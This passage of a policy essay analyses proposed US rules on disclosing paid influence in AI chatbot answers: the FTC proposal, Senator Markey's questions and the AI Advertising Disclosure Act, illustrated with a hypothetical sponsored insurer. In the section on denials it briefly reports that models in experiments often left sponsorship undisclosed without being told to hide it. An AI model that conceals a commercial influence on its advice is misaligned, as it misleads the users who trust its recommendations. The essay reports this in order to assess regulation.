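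However, the law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since comments closed on July 31. Several groups want the FTC to drop the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* to the government acting as an arbiter of truth. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that the FTC was trying to discourage companies from obeying state AI laws, which only Congress can override. Both groups want the FTC to protect consumers, and neither objection defends hidden sponsorship. The FTC could pursue a hidden payment under the ordinary deception test.

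### Senator Markey's questions

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He warned that an advertiser could pay a developer to train a chatbot more heavily on the advertiser's material, and that users might have no way of knowing. He asked each company whether it had made, or intended to make, any commercial agreement "for advertising purposes" that would influence how its chatbot was trained or what it recommended. He also asked what users would see if a commercial relationship influenced an answer, and how the company would find out whether that disclosure worked.

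Markey wanted written answers by February 12, which turned out to be three days after OpenAI's test began. The companies' public statements cover part of what he asked. OpenAI has promised ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic has said ads are not coming to Claude. Those statements don't cover how either company would measure whether a disclosure worked.

The words "for advertising purposes" could also exclude some commercial agreements. A company could license a newspaper's articles, or take a fee on sales completed in the chat, and still truthfully answer that it had no agreement for advertising purposes.

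The FTC could force companies to answer Senator Markey's questions about payment, which he can't do alone. It has used this power, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

### What the bill would require

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in late August. PolicySoup, a website that tracks legislation, lists it as H.R. 10146 and shows that the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

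*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content* (2026) lists two consumer groups as supporters and cites a study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The study is apparently the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, though Magaziner's office did not mention that the researchers had told the models to favour those airlines.

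The bill would apply to anyone who runs an assistant or a generated search summary for consumers and has more than 50,000 monthly active users. It would allow sponsorship, but the operator would have to give notice when an answer:

- mentions, recommends or presents a product, service or entity under a commercial arrangement, whether or not the user asked for a recommendation
- is general in nature and a commercial arrangement has influenced it, for instance through a brand mention, a ranking or an omission
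- draws on a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under a commercial arrangement
- contains an affiliate link or referral code, which typically earns the operator a commission

Under the rule on funded prompts, sources and training data, the duty to disclose depends on what went into the answer. Nobody would need to work out which of Larkfield's 45 mentions in 100 answers its payment had caused, a problem that makes ordinary labels unworkable. But the operator would have to put a notice on all 100 answers, including the 55 that never mention Larkfield. If it left the instruction in the prompt for every conversation, it would also have to show a notice to someone asking about headaches.

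The bill covers omission less well than it first appears to. It mentions omission only for general advice "not framed as product queries", and a traveller who asks for a good insurer has made a product query. If Larkfield had paid only to keep a cheaper rival out of the answer, a regulator would probably have to argue that Larkfield had funded part of the system prompt. That argument might work if the prompt contained an instruction to leave the rival out. It would be harder to make if ordinary software had removed the rival from the list before the list reached the model. Congress could easily close this gap by making omission a separate ground for disclosure.

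### The notice

The notice would have to be clear, conspicuous, in plain language and visible without scrolling. It would have to appear with or before the content it concerns. The operator could not obscure it with colour, type size or placement, and a voice assistant could not read it at a lower volume or a different pitch.

The operator would have to identify the kind of relationship, such as a paid promotion or an affiliate partnership, but not the company that paid. A reader who sees "paid promotion" beside Larkfield's name could work out that Larkfield paid. But if a company paid to have a rival left out of an answer, the reader could not tell who had paid or what was missing, even if the answer was labeled "Sponsored". The European rule for online platforms is better on this point because it requires them to name the payer.

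The notice would also have to stay with a conversation that the user saves, exports or shares. Search engines hardly needed such a rule, because someone who repeats a friend's search gets a new page with its own labels, but a traveller who sends a chat to a partner passes on the advice itself. A notice written into the text would survive copying better than a coloured badge, though the traveller could still paste only the sentence about Larkfield and leave the notice out.

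### Denials, records and questions

The bill would ban designs that obscure the notice. It would also ban instructing an assistant to deny, when a user asks directly, that it is AI or has a commercial relationship. This second ban would do little by itself, because models in the flight experiments often left out the sponsorship even when nobody had told them to hide it.

A broader ban would stop operators from presenting sponsored content as the product of "organic AI reasoning". An assistant could not write "I compared nine policies and Larkfield's is the best" if Larkfield had paid for that conclusion. But the bill does not define organic reasoning, and sound reasoning may have led a model to recommend Larkfield even without the payment.

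Each operator would have to keep an internal registry, updated in real time, of every third-party arrangement that influences its AI-generated content. The public would have no right to see the registry, unlike the European archive of ads. During a conversation, users could ask whether a commercial arrangement had affected any answer they had received.

The bill does not expressly require the reply to be correct. A model's explanation of why it recommended Larkfield isn't reliable, so a sensible operator would have its software check the registry instead. People might well use this right. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, more participants asked the chatbot about its ads than clicked on the "Sponsored" link.

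### Who could sue

The FTC would have to write detailed regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law and issue new ones every three years. The duties would begin after 12 months. The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices, so it would not have to prove that a missing notice was likely to deceive anyone. In this respect the bill resembles the European ban on undisclosed paid ranking.

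State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents, but not while a federal case against the same company over the same violations was under way. Anyone injured by a violation could recover their losses or up to $1,000, whichever was greater. A court could triple that amount if the operator had acted knowingly or wilfully, and the operator would also pay the winner's legal costs. Hidden sponsorship might lead the traveller to pay $40 too much for insurance. Hardly anyone would sue to recover $40, but some people would sue for $1,000 or $3,000.

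### A card, a brand and a newspaper

Suppose the traveller gets an unpaid answer with Larkfield's ad in a card below it. The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that "influences the content of an AI-generated response", so it might not cover the card if the ad had no effect on the answer. But OpenAI has a separate model write an introduction to each ad, and a regulator could treat that text as part of the response.

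If the bill covers the card, "visible without scrolling" is hard to apply, because a user may have to scroll down a long answer to reach the card. A notice at the top of the answer would satisfy the bill's wording but wrongly suggest that Larkfield had paid for the advice. The FTC could solve this by requiring the label to be visible whenever the card is. It could also decide whether a small "Ad" on the right-hand side is conspicuous enough.

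The bill works best when a paid brand appears in general advice, a case that European law on paid ranking covers poorly. If Larkfield had paid for the words "such as Larkfield's" to appear in advice about a skiing holiday, the operator would have to disclose the payment, even though the traveller had not asked for a recommendation.

A licensed news source is a harder case. Suppose an operator pays a newspaper for access to its articles, and the assistant uses one to answer a question about snow conditions. Read literally, the bill would require a notice, because the payment influenced the answer and a third party provided a retrieval source under the deal.

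"Sponsored" would be the wrong label because the newspaper received the money. The operator could write "licensed source", which is accurate and may interest some readers but does not warn them of anything. The notice would be more useful if the newspaper had accepted a lower fee in return for more citations.

### A notice on almost every answer

The newspaper is one of many suppliers. An operator may also buy search results, maps, weather forecasts or share prices, and may pay other companies for examples to fine-tune its model on. All of these affect what the assistant writes. If a model was fine-tuned on purchased examples, every answer it gives might need a notice.

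People learn very little from a notice that appears on every answer. Suppose five answers in every 100 contain a paid recommendation. If the notice appears on those five and on five others, a user who sees it knows there is a 50% chance that the answer contains one. If it appears on all 100, the chance is 5%, the same as before the user read it. More specific wording would help users distinguish "Larkfield paid for this mention" from "this answer uses licensed data", but people who see a notice on every answer may stop reading them. Mufarrige's remark about car engines applies quite well here.

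The definition rightly includes data and preferential access. An airline could give a booking assistant exclusive fares or customer data in return for better treatment in its answers. If the bill covered only cash, companies would soon switch to other forms of compensation.

A narrower definition could cover only exchanges in which a company gives something of value for more favourable treatment of itself, its products or its clients, or for worse treatment of a rival. That would still include both the airline and the newspaper that traded part of its fee for citations, but it would exclude ordinary suppliers, such as a weather service that only sells forecasts. Some deals would be hard to classify, such as a licence with no mention of citations but a suspiciously low price.

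### Proof and company records

An operator accused of selling influence could reply that its model would have recommended Larkfield anyway. The rule on funded inputs partly addresses this defense, since an investigator would need to find only the contract and the instruction. The rest of the bill requires showing that a payment influenced an answer, which would take a comparison that normally only the operator can run.

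The bill also relies on companies to record their own arrangements, and a company willing to hide a sponsor from its users might leave it out of the registry too. But Larkfield, as the sponsor, would have its own copy of the contract, its invoices and probably some emails about whether the money was well spent, and an investigator could check the operator's records against these.

Some commercial influence would not involve a contract. For example, if an operator kept whichever version of its model led to more ad clicks, it is unclear what the operator would enter in the registry.

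The definition of a commercial arrangement does not specify who must make the exchange. If Larkfield paid a marketing firm to plant favourable articles on the web, the operator might have to tell users about a deal it had never heard of. The FTC's regulations would need to limit the duty to arrangements that the operator knows about or could reasonably discover.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The nearest published argument concerns the FTC's July proposal. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller relies on Supreme Court decisions about video games and social media to argue that the government may not control what chatbots say. An operator could adapt this argument to object that the bill forces it to attach the government's message to its own answers.

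The objection is weaker against the bill than against the proposal. To apply the proposal, the FTC would have to decide what an accurate, unsteered answer looks like. The bill would require the operator to state a fact about a payment, without regulating the answer itself. American courts have generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, provided they are not unduly burdensome.

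But much of what an assistant writes is not advertising, and a notice about a licensed weather forecast would be hard to justify on that ground. A narrower definition of "commercial arrangement" would make the law easier to defend in court and more useful to readers.

### Small operators

A recipe assistant run by three people could pass 50,000 monthly users without earning much. Suppose a fault removes the notice from an affiliate link and 5,000 people see one unmarked answer each. At $1,000 a person, damages could in theory reach $5 million. The award would probably be far lower, because each person would have to show an injury and the court could award less than $1,000, but a small company might still give up affiliate links to avoid the risk.

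Under the current draft, even a small operator that only buys search results from a larger company would need a registry and notices. A narrower definition would leave a small operator with almost no obligations if it took no money for recommendations.

The bill would also leave stronger state laws in place, so operators would not have a single national standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year and describes requirements as increasingly fragmented. EPIC replies that more than 80% of state AI bills fail to advance, which makes the count less alarming. It also argues that clear rules put small firms on a more equal footing with large ones, but this is less convincing when a small firm has to follow several different sets of rules, even if each is clear.

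### The case for flexible standards

Companies have some good arguments for a general standard instead of detailed rules. ChatGPT's advertising went from cards to sponsored agents to visual ads in about eight months, and Congress can't amend a statute that quickly. A requirement such as "visible without scrolling" works for a phone but can't be applied to a speaker. Lawmakers may also misunderstand the technology. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes that criticism of the FTC's July proposal, arguing that the Commission misread how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. And nobody yet knows which notice works best in a conversation, so detailed rules could force every company to keep using a poor design.

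Search companies used the flexibility in the FTC's letters to make their labels fainter. Under a flexible standard, someone has to measure whether users understand the notice, but the companies that could most easily do this earn money when users overlook it. In its first regulations under the bill, the FTC could require operators to test their notices on ordinary users and publish the results, while letting operators choose the wording and design.
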